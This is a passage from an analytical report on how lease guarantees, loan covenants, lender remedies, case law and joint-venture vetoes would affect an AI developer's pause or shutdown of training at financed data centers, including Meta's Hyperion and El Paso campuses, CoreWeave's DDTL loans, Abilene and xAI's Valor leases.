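Meta would owe little under the guarantee if the campus sold for a high price, but a high price would mean that someone else wanted to use the site, most likely for AI. Meta would have ended its own work there, but the total amount of AI computing, which the shutdown was meant to reduce, might hardly change. To keep the site out of use, Meta would have to buy it, or renew the lease and leave it empty.

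According to Earthjustice, an exit in 2033 would come less than a third of the way through the power contract, and Laidley might also owe Entergy termination payments. When Meta was Laidley's parent, it guaranteed some of Laidley's obligations to Entergy, up to a cap. According to the motion, Meta may no longer be bound by that promise now that Beignet owns Laidley, and other electricity customers could end up paying for the plants. These are arguments by opponents of the project, but the residual value guarantee was not designed to protect Entergy if Laidley owes it money.

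### Refusing to pay

Meta could also stop paying rent in the middle of a lease. Beignet has almost no other income, so it would soon miss its own payments unless it had cash in reserve. It has Meta's contractual promises but no general claim on Meta's assets. Earthjustice, citing S&P, says the parent company, Meta Platforms, will guarantee to Blue Owl the rent and Meta's other payment obligations.

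A company as rich as Meta would gain little from refusing to pay rent. A court could order it to pay what it owed, and ending the leases early might also trigger the residual value guarantee, which Meta said applies after a termination as well as a non-renewal. Meta would probably pay about as much as if it had waited for the renewal date, plus interest and legal costs. A developer that has run out of money is more likely to default, and bankruptcy law may then limit how much the landlord can claim.

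### Fifteen or twenty years with no exit

IFR reports that initial data center leases used to last 10 to 15 years, but that some now last only four because chips become obsolete quickly and tenants are unsure whether AI will be profitable. Shorter leases could make it easier for developers to shut down, since a tenant with a four-year lease can leave after four years without breaking its contract.

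In the table, the saving appears smaller than the lease lengths imply. A tenant that abandoned the hypothetical 20-year lease in 2033 would leave 16 years of rent unpaid, about $45 billion. Discounted, that rent is worth $27.1 billion, only 12 percent more than the debt Meta's guarantee would have to cover. The two figures are close because the same rent repays the same debt. If the empty campus were worth $10 billion, leaving would cost about $17 billion under the long lease and $14 billion under the guarantee. If the Journal is right that Meta must also return Blue Owl's investment of about $3 billion, the difference nearly disappears.

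The short lease still has advantages. Meta can leave on a known date without defaulting, and the sale determines how much it owes. A tenant that walked out of a 20-year lease could face years of litigation over the owner's loss. In New York, a commercial landlord does not have to look for a replacement tenant, although many other states require a reasonable effort. Meta's cap might also save it a lot of money in a severe slump, but only if the cap is well below the remaining debt.

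However, KBRA notes that Oracle is allowed to sublet space in Michigan, usually without the landlord's consent, so it could give up the computing and recover some of the rent from a new user. As with a sale at Hyperion, this would work only if somebody wanted the space, and it would keep the site running.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet's bonds will cost over $5 billion more in interest than ordinary Meta bonds would have, and that Meta will pay the difference through higher rent. The extra cost buys Meta both the right to leave and the accounting treatment.

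Short leases therefore make little difference to a pause, because the tenant owes rent for the current term either way. They make a permanent exit cheaper mainly when the site is easy to sell. In a collapse, the guarantee puts most of the cost back on the tenant, unless the guarantee has a low cap. The reply to the optimistic view of short leases is largely right about money, but it understates how valuable it is to be able to leave without breaching the lease.

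Few developers could get Meta's terms, because the value of the guarantee depends on the finances of the company that gives it. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no public credit ratings, could not support infrastructure financing on this scale alone and in effect rely on the credit of larger companies. For OpenAI, Oracle bears much of the long-term commitment. highyieldharry reports that Oracle has promised $248 billion in data center leases lasting 15 to 19 years, while its $300 billion contract with OpenAI lasts only five. If OpenAI declined to renew, Oracle would still have a decade or more of rent to pay and a strong reason to find another customer for the machines.

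## Loan covenants and what happens when they are broken

An SPV that supplies computing to a developer has made covenants with its lenders, which are promises to do certain things, avoid others, or keep a financial ratio above a minimum. The developer normally has not signed the loan agreement, so it cannot breach it. But if the developer stops paying for a cluster, that can put the SPV in breach, and the lenders may then be able to demand immediate repayment of the full loan.

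Much of one such contract, CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), is public. It covers a $3.1 billion delayed draw term loan called DDTL 5.0, which the borrower draws in stages as it buys equipment. The borrower is an SPV that buys GPU servers and uses them to supply computing under two customer contracts. CoreWeave withheld the customers' names, the terms of their contracts and the insurance requirements. According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the loan is due in November 2031, CoreWeave guarantees it, and substantially all of the SPV's assets serve as collateral.

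### What CoreWeave's SPV promised

None of the published covenants requires the SPV to keep its chips in use. The SPV must keep the property its business needs in good repair and working order, but a cluster that was switched off would meet that requirement as long as someone maintained it. Failing to maintain the property is a breach only if it would reasonably be expected to have a "material adverse effect", which the agreement defines as serious harm to the SPV's business or finances, to its ability to pay, or to the lenders' rights.

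The SPV also may not "fundamentally alter the character" of its business. A pause would hardly do that, though closing the cluster permanently might. The SPV can sell computing only in connection with its two customer contracts, apart from an exception that CoreWeave has redacted. If a customer stopped using its machines and stopped paying, CoreWeave would need the lenders' consent to offer them to others, or a replacement contract acceptable to the lenders' agent, the Morgan Stanley company that administers the loan.

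The rules on disposals are much stricter. The SPV may dispose of worn-out, obsolete or surplus property in the ordinary course of business, but not GPU servers. It can transfer those to its own subsidiaries, which also guarantee the loan, and there is a narrow exception for certain assets under an agreement with a data center operator. Otherwise it needs the lenders' permission, even if the servers are obsolete or surplus. Without it, selling or scrapping the servers to decommission the cluster would be a breach with no grace period. Destroying them would probably count as a disposal too, and if it didn't, it would still break the promise to keep them in working order.

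Most of the loan's value to the lenders lies in the customer contracts, and several covenants protect those contracts. The SPV must perform its side of them and enforce its rights, by suing if necessary. It needs the consent of lenders holding more than half of the debt to suspend or cancel a contract, waive a serious default by a customer, or change an important term, if doing so would be likely to have a material adverse effect. If a developer asked for six weeks free of charge for safety work, CoreWeave might be able to agree on its own if the concession were small, but forgiving a large share of the SPV's income would require a lender vote.

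### The 1.35 test

The debt service coverage ratio is the cash available to pay debt divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. After the period for drawing the loan, which ended by September 30, 2026, CoreWeave's SPV must keep this ratio at 1.35 or above. It calculates the ratio every month, using figures from the previous three months. The available cash is mainly what customers have paid, minus running costs such as rent and electricity.

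Suppose that over three months the customers pay $200 million, running costs are $50 million, and $100 million of interest and principal falls due. The SPV has $150 million available for its lenders, which is a ratio of 1.50. If that cash falls by 10 percent, to $135 million, the ratio reaches the limit:

1.50 × 0.90 = 1.35

Any further fall would breach the covenant. A 7.5 percent fall in what the customers pay is enough to cause the $15 million drop, because the running costs in this example stay the same. At 1.35, the SPV's cash could fall by another 26 percent before it could no longer pay its lenders in full. The covenant therefore gives lenders a say well before they lose any money. Meta's Hyperion project, with an expected ratio of 1.12, would fail this test, but its lenders can rely on Meta's rent and guarantee.

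A missed month lowers the ratio far more than a 10 percent dip. If the customers in the example failed to pay for one of the three months, the SPV would receive $133 million and have $83 million left after running costs, a ratio of 0.83. CoreWeave would have to put in about $52 million of its own money to bring the ratio back to 1.35.

The SPV must also keep a cash reserve equal to the next three months' interest and one month's principal. It can use the reserve to make payments when income falls short, but must refill it within 15 business days. The reserve would help cover payments during a short interruption, but CoreWeave would soon have to come up with the cash to refill it.

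### When the customer pauses

If a customer stops training but keeps paying, nobody has breached the loan. The SPV receives the same cash, its contracts remain in force, and its servers stay where the lenders expect them. If the SPV pays for power, its ratio might even improve, because idle chips use less electricity.

If the customer stops paying, it breaches its service contract. The SPV then breaches the coverage ratio, and it may miss its own payments once its reserve runs out. CoreWeave must then either put in money or face a claim on its guarantee. Either way, CoreWeave bears the loss before the lenders do, and it would try to recover the money from the customer.

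As a middle course, the parties might agree to suspend the contract during the pause, with no service and no fees. But under CoreWeave's agreement, suspending the customer contracts "for any reason" is an event of default, meaning a listed event that gives the lenders their remedies, unless the SPV finds a comparable replacement within 90 days. The wording leaves some doubt about whether suspending one of the two contracts is enough. It also doesn't deal clearly with a suspension that ends by itself after, say, six weeks, though the lenders would probably have to wait out the 90 days and would then have no default to act on.

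| What happens | Who is in breach | Time to put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The customer leaves the chips idle and pays | Nobody, unless the service contract requires use | Not needed |
| The customer and the SPV suspend the contract | The SPV | 90 days to find a replacement |
| The customer stops paying | The customer, then the SPV | Depends on what the SPV fails to do |
| The customer lawfully ends the whole contract early | The SPV | None under the loan |
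| CoreWeave scraps the servers | The SPV | None |

For lenders, the safest pause is therefore one in which the developer stops its own work but keeps paying the bill and leaves the contract unchanged.

### From breach to acceleration

The SPV must tell the lenders' agent about a default within three business days of learning of it. For most positive duties, including upkeep and insurance, the SPV has 30 days to fix a breach from the time it knows of the problem or receives notice. Unpaid interest becomes an event of default after three business days. Breaching most prohibitions, such as the one on selling servers, is immediately an event of default.

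CoreWeave has longer to deal with missed principal or a low ratio, because it can cure either by adding money to the SPV. The deadline is 30 days after the payment date for missed principal and 15 days after the relevant accounts are due for a low ratio. Accounts for a ratio measured at the end of June 2027 would be due by August 29, so CoreWeave would have until September 13, and the lenders could not call the loan over that breach before then. After an initial period with no limit, CoreWeave may use this right in no more than three of any four consecutive months. If it had the cash, it could cover a nonpaying customer's shortfall for about three months, but in the fourth it would need the lenders' forbearance.

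A breach of a customer contract serious enough to let either side end it would at first only require the SPV to hold back cash that it could otherwise have passed up to CoreWeave. During the drawing period, this or any other default also entitled the lenders to refuse further advances. That power has lapsed for DDTL 5.0, but it could matter a great deal for a half-built cluster, such as one that Anthropic's chip lenders are still financing in stages. Their agreement is not public.

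After an event of default, lenders holding more than half of the debt can either waive the default or instruct the agent to accelerate the loan, which makes all of it payable at once. If the SPV files for bankruptcy, acceleration is automatic. Acceleration before May 2029 also triggers a premium, which in the second year is 2 percent of the loan, or up to $62 million. The lenders can then claim under CoreWeave's guarantee and try to seize the collateral.

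A majority of lenders could excuse a low ratio caused by a safety pause, but every lender must agree to postpone a scheduled payment, so a single lender could insist on receiving its interest on time. CoreWeave can replace a lender that refuses consent if another investor will buy that lender's share of the loan at face value.

The wording of the remedies clause might slow the lenders down. It refers to an event of default "caused by any Credit Party", meaning the SPV or a subsidiary that guarantees the loan. CoreWeave could argue that the lenders have no right to accelerate the loan when the customer alone caused the default. The lenders would answer that this reading would make the default for contracts suspended for any reason meaningless. They probably have the better argument, but the dispute could last longer than a short pause.

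Under a cross-default clause, a borrower's default on one loan also counts as a default on another. A cross-acceleration clause is narrower and applies only when the other loan's lenders have demanded early repayment. CoreWeave's clause looks closer to cross-acceleration, and it covers only debts above $35 million owed by the SPV, its subsidiaries or its immediate owner. The SPV has little other debt.

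The greater danger is that DDTL 5.0 could trigger defaults on CoreWeave's other borrowings. This could happen if the lenders demanded immediate repayment and CoreWeave could not honor its guarantee. CoreWeave (2026), announcing another loan in August, said it had raised more than $30 billion in debt and equity so far that year. Whether the trouble spread would depend on the wording of each agreement, but in a bad case, one developer's unpaid bill could threaten machines that other developers were using.

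### Terms that lenders loosen and tighten

Lenders do not always use their rights. DDTL 3.0, an earlier CoreWeave loan, depends on a contract with OpenAI. In December 2025 every lender on that loan agreed to new terms, set out in CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026). The borrowers do not have to meet the required coverage ratio of 1.40 until after October 1, 2027. CoreWeave could also cure shortfalls by adding money any number of times until October 28, 2026.

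In return for the amendment, CoreWeave had to send the lenders monthly updates through May 2026 and try to get its on-site construction consultant to confirm some of the information, which suggests that late building work was the reason for the change. Important changes to the OpenAI contract now also require the consent of the banks that arranged the loan, as long as those banks keep more than half of their original shares of it. The amendment is evidence that lenders will renegotiate, but it is weaker evidence of how much they gave up, because CoreWeave filed the new terms without the old ones beside them.

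It contains a second test that would matter in a pause. From February 2026, the amounts billed to OpenAI or received from it, plus any money CoreWeave adds, must total at least 85 percent of the projected amount over three months. If OpenAI stopped its work but CoreWeave kept billing it, the test result would not change. If they agreed on a month without bills, the figure would fall to about 67 percent, assuming equal monthly amounts, and CoreWeave would have to make up the shortfall.

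DDTL 2.0, an even older loan, follows the same pattern. CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) records five amendments in the 16 months after May 2024, one combined with a "Limited Waiver", but gives no details of what the lenders waived. Lenders to a growing company with its contracts intact have good reason to be patient, because collecting fees from a working cluster is easier than finding a buyer for thousands of used servers. They would have less reason to be patient if the customer had stopped paying. If several developers paused at once and the resale price of chips was falling, some lenders might want to recover their money before the others did.

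The loan that CoreWeave announced in August lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average only three. When those contracts end, CoreWeave can renew them or rent the machines to others, subject to conditions in the loan agreement. A developer that decided for safety reasons not to renew could leave without breaking its contract, and the lenders have knowingly accepted the risk that CoreWeave finds no replacement. In return, they charge 5.5 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate, compared with 4.5 for DDTL 5.0, which adds $26 million a year on the full $2.6 billion.

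Other lenders were becoming more nervous. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) report in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that debt marketed in October for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway carried high interest rates and a credit-rating provision. Some provisions of this kind raise the interest rate if a named company's rating falls, while others require extra collateral or early repayment. The difference would matter greatly in a pause, but Volta's loan documents are not public.

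If the provision depended on the rating of the company paying for the computing, a pause could expose the borrower to higher costs or a demand for repayment even though nobody had missed a payment. A rating agency might downgrade the company because it was earning less from its models. Unlike a ratio covenant, which responds to a cash shortfall that has already happened, a rating provision can respond to an agency's opinion about the future. A pause that is harmless under DDTL 5.0 might therefore not be harmless under a loan of this type.

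### One bondholder and Windstream

Borrowers also find it harder to count on lenders' patience when a few investors can act alone. Windstream, an American telephone and internet company, had promised some of its bondholders that it and its subsidiaries would not sell property and lease it back, except on strict conditions. In 2015 it moved much of its network into a separate property company and kept using it under a lease. Windstream's parent, which had made no such promise, was the only tenant named in the lease. The bondholders kept receiving their interest.

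More than two years later, the hedge fund Aurelius, which had acquired over a quarter of one series of the bonds, gave notice of default through the bonds' trustee. Windstream tried to get the breach waived by a vote of bondholders. It issued new bonds of the same series to investors who agreed to the waiver, so that the holders in favor outnumbered Aurelius.

In *U.S. Bank v. Windstream* (2019), the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for Aurelius on both points. Judge Jesse Furman held that, regardless of who had signed the lease, the subsidiaries had in effect leased the network back, because they used it and Windstream's business funded the rent. He also held that the bond terms did not permit the new bonds, so their holders' votes could not save the company. Aurelius won a judgment of about $310 million. The ruling exposed Windstream to demands for repayment of its other debt,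 which exceeded $5 billion, and it filed for bankruptcy ten days later.

Windstream accused Aurelius of holding credit default swaps, which pay out when a company defaults, and many commentators believed it did. An investor in that position can gain more from a default than it loses on its bonds. To guard against this, the DDTL 5.0 agreement gives no independent vote to a lender that would profit overall from a default, unless it is a regulated bank. The agreement also leaves enforcement to the agent, acting for the majority, so a lender with a quarter of the loan could not do what Aurelius did.

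Bonds are more exposed because their terms commonly allow holders of 25 percent to declare a default, and because they are easy to trade. The threshold for Hyperion's bonds is not public. A developer or SPV that relied on a fine distinction, such as the one between an unused contract and a suspended one, would have to expect that someone might buy the bonds to test it. The judge's approach in Windstream also suggests that a court would look at who actually used and paid for the machines, not only at what the parties called their arrangement.

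### How freely lenders may use their rights

New York law, which governs DDTL 5.0, implies a duty of good faith in every contract. Borrowers in trouble often argue that this duty forbids a lender to use its rights harshly. Two federal appeals courts have treated this argument very differently.

In *K.M.C. v. Irving Trust* (1985), a grocery company in Tennessee had a $3.5 million line of credit with Irving Trust. All of its receipts went into an account that only the bank could use, so it depended on the bank's advances to stay open. When it asked for $800,000, which was within the limit, the bank refused without warning. The company collapsed. The Sixth Circuit upheld a jury's award of $7.5 million, reasoning that good faith required the bank to give the company time to look for money elsewhere unless the bank had a valid business reason for refusing at once.

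*Kham and Nate's Shoes v. First Bank of Whiting* (1990) concerned a Chicago shoe retailer that was already in bankruptcy. The bank offered it a $300,000 line of credit under a contract that let either side cancel on five days' notice, then stopped lending after advancing about $75,000. A bankruptcy judge thought this inequitable and penalized the bank, but the Seventh Circuit reversed. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that companies with contracts are "entitled to enforce them to the letter", however much this hurts the other side. He reasoned that the duty of good faith fills gaps in a contract but does not override its written terms. He expressly disagreed with *K.M.C.* insofar as it required more notice than the contract did.

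New York's own courts are closer to Easterbrook. In *Graf v. Hope Building Corp.* (1930), a clerk's arithmetic error left an interest payment about $400 short, and New York's highest court let the lender demand immediate repayment of the entire mortgage. In *Fifty States Management v. Pioneer Auto Parks* (1979), a case about a lease, the same court said a judge may refuse to enforce acceleration if the creditor behaved oppressively, or if the debtor made an honest mistake and quickly corrected it without harming the creditor. A safety pause is deliberate, so a borrower could not easily call a resulting covenant breach a mistake.

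A lender's motive would therefore matter little once a real event of default existed. Lenders who disliked a pause, or wanted a better interest rate, could use whatever remedies the contract gives them for a breach of the 1.35 test. *K.M.C.* would be more useful to a borrower whose lender had discretion over whether to advance money and cut off funding without notice. The DDTL 5.0 lenders had no such discretion because they promised to lend if the listed conditions were met, so refusing in that case would have been an ordinary breach of contract.

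Lenders take a larger risk when they use a threat of default to run the borrower's business. In *State National Bank of El Paso v. Farah Manufacturing* (1984), banks had lent to a Texas clothing maker under an agreement that let them object to changes of management. When William Farah tried to return as chief executive, the banks warned the board that they would call the loan, although they had not decided to do so. The company appointed other people, who did badly. A Texas appeals court upheld a judgment of nearly $19 million against the lenders for fraud, duress and interference.

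### Could a lender demand a stop on safety grounds?

Lenders might sometimes want a cluster shut down, for example if they learned that a customer was using their collateral for a training run that the customer's own engineers considered dangerous. CoreWeave's lenders could find out more, since their agent may inspect the SPV's property and records and ask for information about its operations. But it would be much harder for them to use that information to demand that the run stop.

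The SPV has promised to obey the laws and government orders that apply to it or its property, but a violation breaches this covenant only if it would be likely to have a material adverse effect. A training run can be dangerous without being illegal. Even if the run broke an AI safety law, the SPV might not have breached the covenant, because the law might apply only to the company training the model and not to the one renting out the chips. But the SPV would have to comply with a government order addressed to the data center.

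Insurance offers the lenders a somewhat better route. The SPV must maintain the cover listed in a schedule to the agreement, with no exception for minor failures. If an insurer canceled a required policy because of what the machines were doing, the SPV would have 30 days to restore the cover or find another insurer. It might then have to choose between dropping its customer and defaulting on its loan. But property insurers mostly worry about fire, theft and equipment failure, and may not know or care what a model is being trained to do. CoreWeave has not published the schedule, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires any policy that would cover harm caused by an AI system.

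Some loans make a material adverse effect a default by itself, but DDTL 5.0 uses the phrase to limit other promises and in one of the conditions for signing. Lenders with such a default clause would need strong evidence to use it. In a 2001 merger dispute over the meatpacker IBP, a Delaware judge applying New York law held that a similar clause required a lasting threat to the company's earnings, not a short setback. Lenders would struggle to meet that test by citing fear of a future catastrophe while the customer was still paying. The same reasoning would protect a developer whose pause reduced a borrower's income for only a few weeks.

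Even a proven breach would entitle the lenders only to their money and collateral, not to choose what the chips compute. They could offer to waive the breach if the SPV stopped the run, but the SPV would need a right under its service contract to cut the customer off. If the lenders threatened to declare a default when there was no genuine one, they would risk a claim like the one that succeeded against Farah's banks.

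## What joint-venture partners and independent directors can veto

Lenders usually have to wait for a default before they can interfere with a borrower's plans. A joint-venture partner can veto some plans at any time, but its vote covers only what the venture itself does. Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of the Hyperion venture. Their ownership gives them a vote on whether the venture sells or demolishes a data hall, but not on what Meta trains there.

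### How partners divide control

Many American joint ventures are limited liability companies (LLCs). The owners, called members, sign an LLC agreement that sets out who makes which decisions. If a Delaware agreement doesn't specify who manages the company, the members do, and those with more than half of the profit share decide. Investors usually agree to have a manager or a board run the company instead.

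A member's power therefore need not match its share. In a Niagara Falls property venture described in a court opinion on Justia, two members each owned half, but their agreement made one of them, Eureka, the managing member. A managing member typically handles routine business, while the agreement lists reserved matters, decisions that need a named partner's consent. In a property venture, these often include selling the site, borrowing, and signing or ending a major lease. A partner with a 20 percent share can block any decision that needs its consent, even if all the other partners favor it.

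Few joint-venture agreements for AI infrastructure are public. One exception is the partly redacted agreement of Stateline Power (2025), a Texas company that owns gas turbines. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out turbines, owns 50.1 percent of Stateline. The filed copy omits the name of the other partner's parent, but Longport links that partner to xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX.

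Stateline's list of "Fundamental Actions" includes dissolving the company and making, changing or ending most contracts between the company and its partners, including the turbine rental to xAI's affiliate. Two other items protect a partner that has failed to contribute its share of capital, which suggests that partners keep some say over the listed actions even after defaulting. The published list does not mention switching turbines on or off.

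If the partners disagree about a reserved matter, they are deadlocked, and the venture normally carries on under its existing contracts. A deadlock over demolition therefore leaves the building standing and the tenant in possession. Many agreements send the dispute to senior executives first and then allow a buy-sell, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. Suppose each partner owns half and one values the venture at $10 billion. The other must either sell its half for $5 billion or buy the first partner's half for the same amount. This gives the first partner a reason to name a fair price, unless it knows that the other cannot raise $5 billion.

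A developer that wanted to close a site could use a buy-sell clause to remove its partner's veto, though the site's lenders would keep their own rights. Stateline's agreement has a narrower version, which lets one partner buy the other out after certain events, including some defaults. If the partners cannot agree on a value within 30 days, the seller names three investment banks, the buyer picks one, and that bank's valuation binds both. The agreement also has a drag-along clause, which lets one partner force the other to join in a sale of the whole company and so may leave the other with no real veto over the sale.

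Often one partner operates the asset for a fee, and the others can remove it only for serious misconduct or breach. Stateline's operator is a Solaris company, and the agreement allows for a replacement. Solaris, as operator, and xAI's affiliate, as customer, each have a contract with the company they partly own. The agreement therefore treats some decisions, such as whether to accuse a partner of a serious breach, as conflicts of interest. Such clauses normally leave the decision to the other partner. If xAI's affiliate stopped paying for turbines, it probably could not use its 49.9 percent stake to prevent Stateline from enforcing the rental contract.

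### The venture's decisions and the tenant's

A landlord gives up possession of its building for the length of a lease, and the landlord's owners cannot vote to take it back early. The table shows how this applies to a venture that owns a building and rents it to a developer that supplies its own chips.

| Decision | Who makes it | What a partner with a veto can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | The tenant | Nothing |
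| Leave the chips idle and pay rent | The tenant | Press the venture to enforce any duty to operate |
| Decline to renew the lease | The tenant | Nothing, but it can vote on the site's next use |
| Suspend or reduce the rent | The tenant and the venture | Block the concession |
| Sell the site | The venture | Block the sale, unless a drag-along applies |
| Demolish the halls | The venture | Block the demolition |
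| Borrow against the site | The venture | Block the loan |

If Meta stopped training at Hyperion over the objections of Blue Owl's funds, the funds might outvote Meta on every ordinary question before the venture, but those votes would not restart the training. At most, the venture could enforce the lease, and courts rarely order a tenant to operate. The funds would be equally powerless to stop a training run they thought was dangerous.

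Meta could not demolish the halls on its own authority because they belong to the venture, and an owner with 80 percent of the votes could probably defeat the proposal without a special veto. A majority owner that cannot stop a pause may therefore still be able to prevent the building's permanent closure. The partners' votes don't cover chips that belong to the tenant, so if the tenant left, the venture could be left with an empty but usable data center.

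A pause could come before the partners mainly if the developer asked for a rent holiday, which it would need only if it couldn't afford the rent. It would be asking the partners, who own its landlord, for a favor, and they could attach conditions, such as a date for restarting.

### Refusing consent out of self-interest

A partner that blocked a shutdown to protect its investment might be abusing its position under the law. That depends largely on whether the partner owes the venture fiduciary duties, which are duties to act carefully and loyally in the company's interest.

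In Delaware, managers and controlling members owe fiduciary duties by default, but the LLC agreement can limit or remove them. According to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), the agreement can remove every duty except the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten duty that borrowers also invoke against harsh lenders. The firm also warns that unclear drafting can leave fiduciary duties in force when the partners meant to remove them.

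The leading case on vetoes concerns Genitrix, a biotechnology company that Andrew Segal founded. Its Class B investors, including Fisk Ventures, had put rights, which let them make the company buy back their shares. Quimbee's *Fisk Ventures, LLC v. Segal* recounts that Segal believed these rights scared off new investors. The Class B investors refused to give up or suspend the rights, and they did not approve a document Segal wanted to use to raise money. Genitrix ran out of cash. Fisk sued to dissolve it, and Segal replied that the investors had ruined the company to protect themselves.

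In May 2008 Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed Segal's claims. Potter Anderson's *Fisk Ventures, LLC v. Segal* explains his reasons. The agreement said members had only the duties it expressly stated, and it stated no fiduciary duties. Segal also pointed to a clause that excused members from liability except for serious wrongdoing such as gross negligence, but Chandler held that a clause limiting liability does not create a duty. The implied covenant did not help Segal either, because the agreement already covered new financing by requiring supermajority approval. The investors were free to use their votes under the agreement to bargain hard.

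Fisk also got the dissolution it had asked for. Potter Anderson's *Fisk Ventures, LLC v. Segal, et al* records that Chandler ordered it in March 2009. Delaware judges can dissolve a company when its members can no longer practicably run it as their agreement requires. A data center venture with a paying tenant is much less likely to reach that point, since it can collect rent even while its owners disagree.

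If a joint-venture agreement gave a partner a vote on demolishing a data center and removed its fiduciary duties, the partner would face fairly low legal risk under *Fisk* for voting no to avoid losing money. It would not have to weigh the danger to the public. Meta could rely on the same rule if it had a veto and used it to block the sale of an empty campus to a rival.

The implied covenant still forbids some conduct. In *Dieckman v. Regency* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court let an investor's claim proceed because a partnership's managers had allegedly used misleading statements to win an approval that protected them from suit. A partner could face a similar claim if it invented a safety problem to obtain consent to a shutdown, or hid a real one to prevent a shutdown. Where the contract gives a partner discretion without saying how to use it, the covenant can also forbid an arbitrary or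 dishonest choice.

One judge went further and used the covenant to get around a blocking right. Oxbow Carbon's agreement let some investors seek a sale of the whole company, but only if every member received at least 1.5 times its investment. Holders of 1.4 percent would have received less, so on a literal reading they could stop the sale. According to LexBlog, the judge called that result harsh. In February 2018 he ruled that the partners had left a gap in the agreement when they admitted these members, and he filled it with the terms they would probably have agreed on. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Applies The Covenant Of Good Faith And Fair Dealing* suggested the ruling might be the definitive decision on the subject. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling on this point because it found no gap, so the small holders kept their protection.

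That reversal makes it harder to argue that a venture agreement has an unwritten exception for dangerous AI. A developer would have to show that the partners did not foresee the problem and would have agreed to the exception if they had. Companies that have discussed the risks of AI in public for years could not easily claim that they failed to foresee it.

The stronger precedents against a selfish veto come from companies that still had fiduciary duties. National Law Review describes an LLC whose preferred investors approved a deal over other holders' objections. The objectors' fiduciary claim survived a motion to dismiss. In a 2018 case about the software company Basho Technologies, an investor had used its vetoes to block other funding and then made Basho accept the investor's own terms. The Court of Chancery held that the investor had taken control, therefore owed fiduciary duties, and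 had to pay about $20 million. Basho was a corporation, and Delaware lets LLCs, but not corporations, remove the duty of loyalty. A joint-venture partner that blocked the venture's funding in order to buy its data center cheaply would run a similar risk if the venture's agreement had left fiduciary duties in place.

### Meta at Hyperion and El Paso

Neither of Meta's joint-venture agreements is public, so outsiders don't know which decisions need Meta's consent. Meta has announced who owns the ventures and who manages the property.

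BlackRock's funds own 80 percent of the El Paso venture, the same share Blue Owl has in Hyperion. Meta (2026) put the cost of the campus at about $14 billion, excluding chips. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings worth $2.3 billion and took back about $1 billion in cash, for a net contribution of about $1.3 billion at closing. BlackRock's side put in $4.9 billion.

Meta has far more at stake as a tenant than as a partner. Its residual value guarantee at El Paso works like the one at Hyperion, with a threshold that starts at about $13 billion and falls over time. Demolition would destroy much of the property's value, so even if BlackRock's funds agreed to it, they would probably insist that Meta cover their loss. A sale to another AI company would reduce what Meta owed under the guarantee, so Meta might be tempted to vote for one even if it had left to take the site out of use.

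Meta is also the property manager at both campuses. A property manager typically looks after the power supply, cooling and security, so Meta's staff or contractors would probably carry out any order to shut a building down. A majority owner that wanted to cut the power would need Meta's cooperation or the right to replace Meta as manager. The management agreements, which would show whether the owners have that right, are also unpublished. Replacing Meta would not end its lease, and a new manager would have no right to log in to Meta's servers or choose what they run.

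The bondholders may also have a say in how the majority votes. Quartz (2026) reports that Project Sopaipilla Holdings, a company tied to BlackRock's stake, issued the El Paso bonds, and that Hyperion has a similar structure. The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* quotes a rating agency as saying that the El Paso bonds lack a direct pledge of assets. Lenders in this position commonly make the holding company promise not to approve a sale or a change to the main lease without their consent. If Sopaipilla made such a promise, BlackRock's funds would need the bondholders' consent for either step, even if they wanted to help Meta.

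### The owners of the Abilene site

At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the AI developer appears to have no vote in the venture. PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026) identifies the owners as Blue Owl, the data center builder Crusoe, and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. They began with a $3.4 billion venture in 2024, and Crusoe (2025) announced a second phase that brought the total to $15 billion for 1.2 gigawatts. The partners have not published their agreement, the size of each one's share, or the list of reserved matters.

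PFI describes OpenAI and Oracle as the tenants. But Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025) says that a single Fortune 100 company leased all of the first phase, which fits Oracle but not OpenAI. If Oracle is the only tenant, OpenAI buys computing there from Oracle and has no direct contract with the owners. OpenAI could still stop its own training run, but it could not vote against a sale of the site or prevent the owners from finding another user once Oracle's lease ended.

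Crusoe partly owns, builds and operates the site, so its partners would need a right to remove Crusoe if they disagreed with it about how to run the building. The campus belongs to another company, Lancium, which has borrowed separately to support the first 1.2 gigawatts. Demolishing or converting the halls might therefore require the consent of the venture, Lancium and two sets of lenders.

In March 2026 PFI reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a planned 800-megawatt expansion after talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta was considering taking the space. The owners had good reason to welcome Meta, and a developer in OpenAI's position would have had no vote to keep the capacity unused.

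### The vehicles behind xAI's chips and turbines

xAI rents many of its chips from Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that the investment firm Valor Equity Partners manages. According to tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*, the fund bought $5.4 billion of computing equipment with help from Apollo and leased it to an xAI subsidiary. Nvidia is a limited partner. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and the limited partners mostly supply money, so Nvidia probably cannot tell the fund what to do with the chips. The partnership agreement, which is unpublished, may give it a veto over some sales or loans.

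SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), filed before its IPO, lists three equipment leases from Valor with total payments of $20.2 billion. SpaceX or a subsidiary guarantees them. JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* reports that xAI's side kept operational control of the chips while Valor acted much like a secured lender. If that account is right, xAI can idle the chips without Valor's permission but would need Valor's consent to scrap them.

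Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. SpaceX planned to have its audit committee review deals with its own directors, and Gracias was not expected to be on the committee. If xAI wanted Valor to suspend the rent during a pause, both Valor and the committee might have to approve the change.

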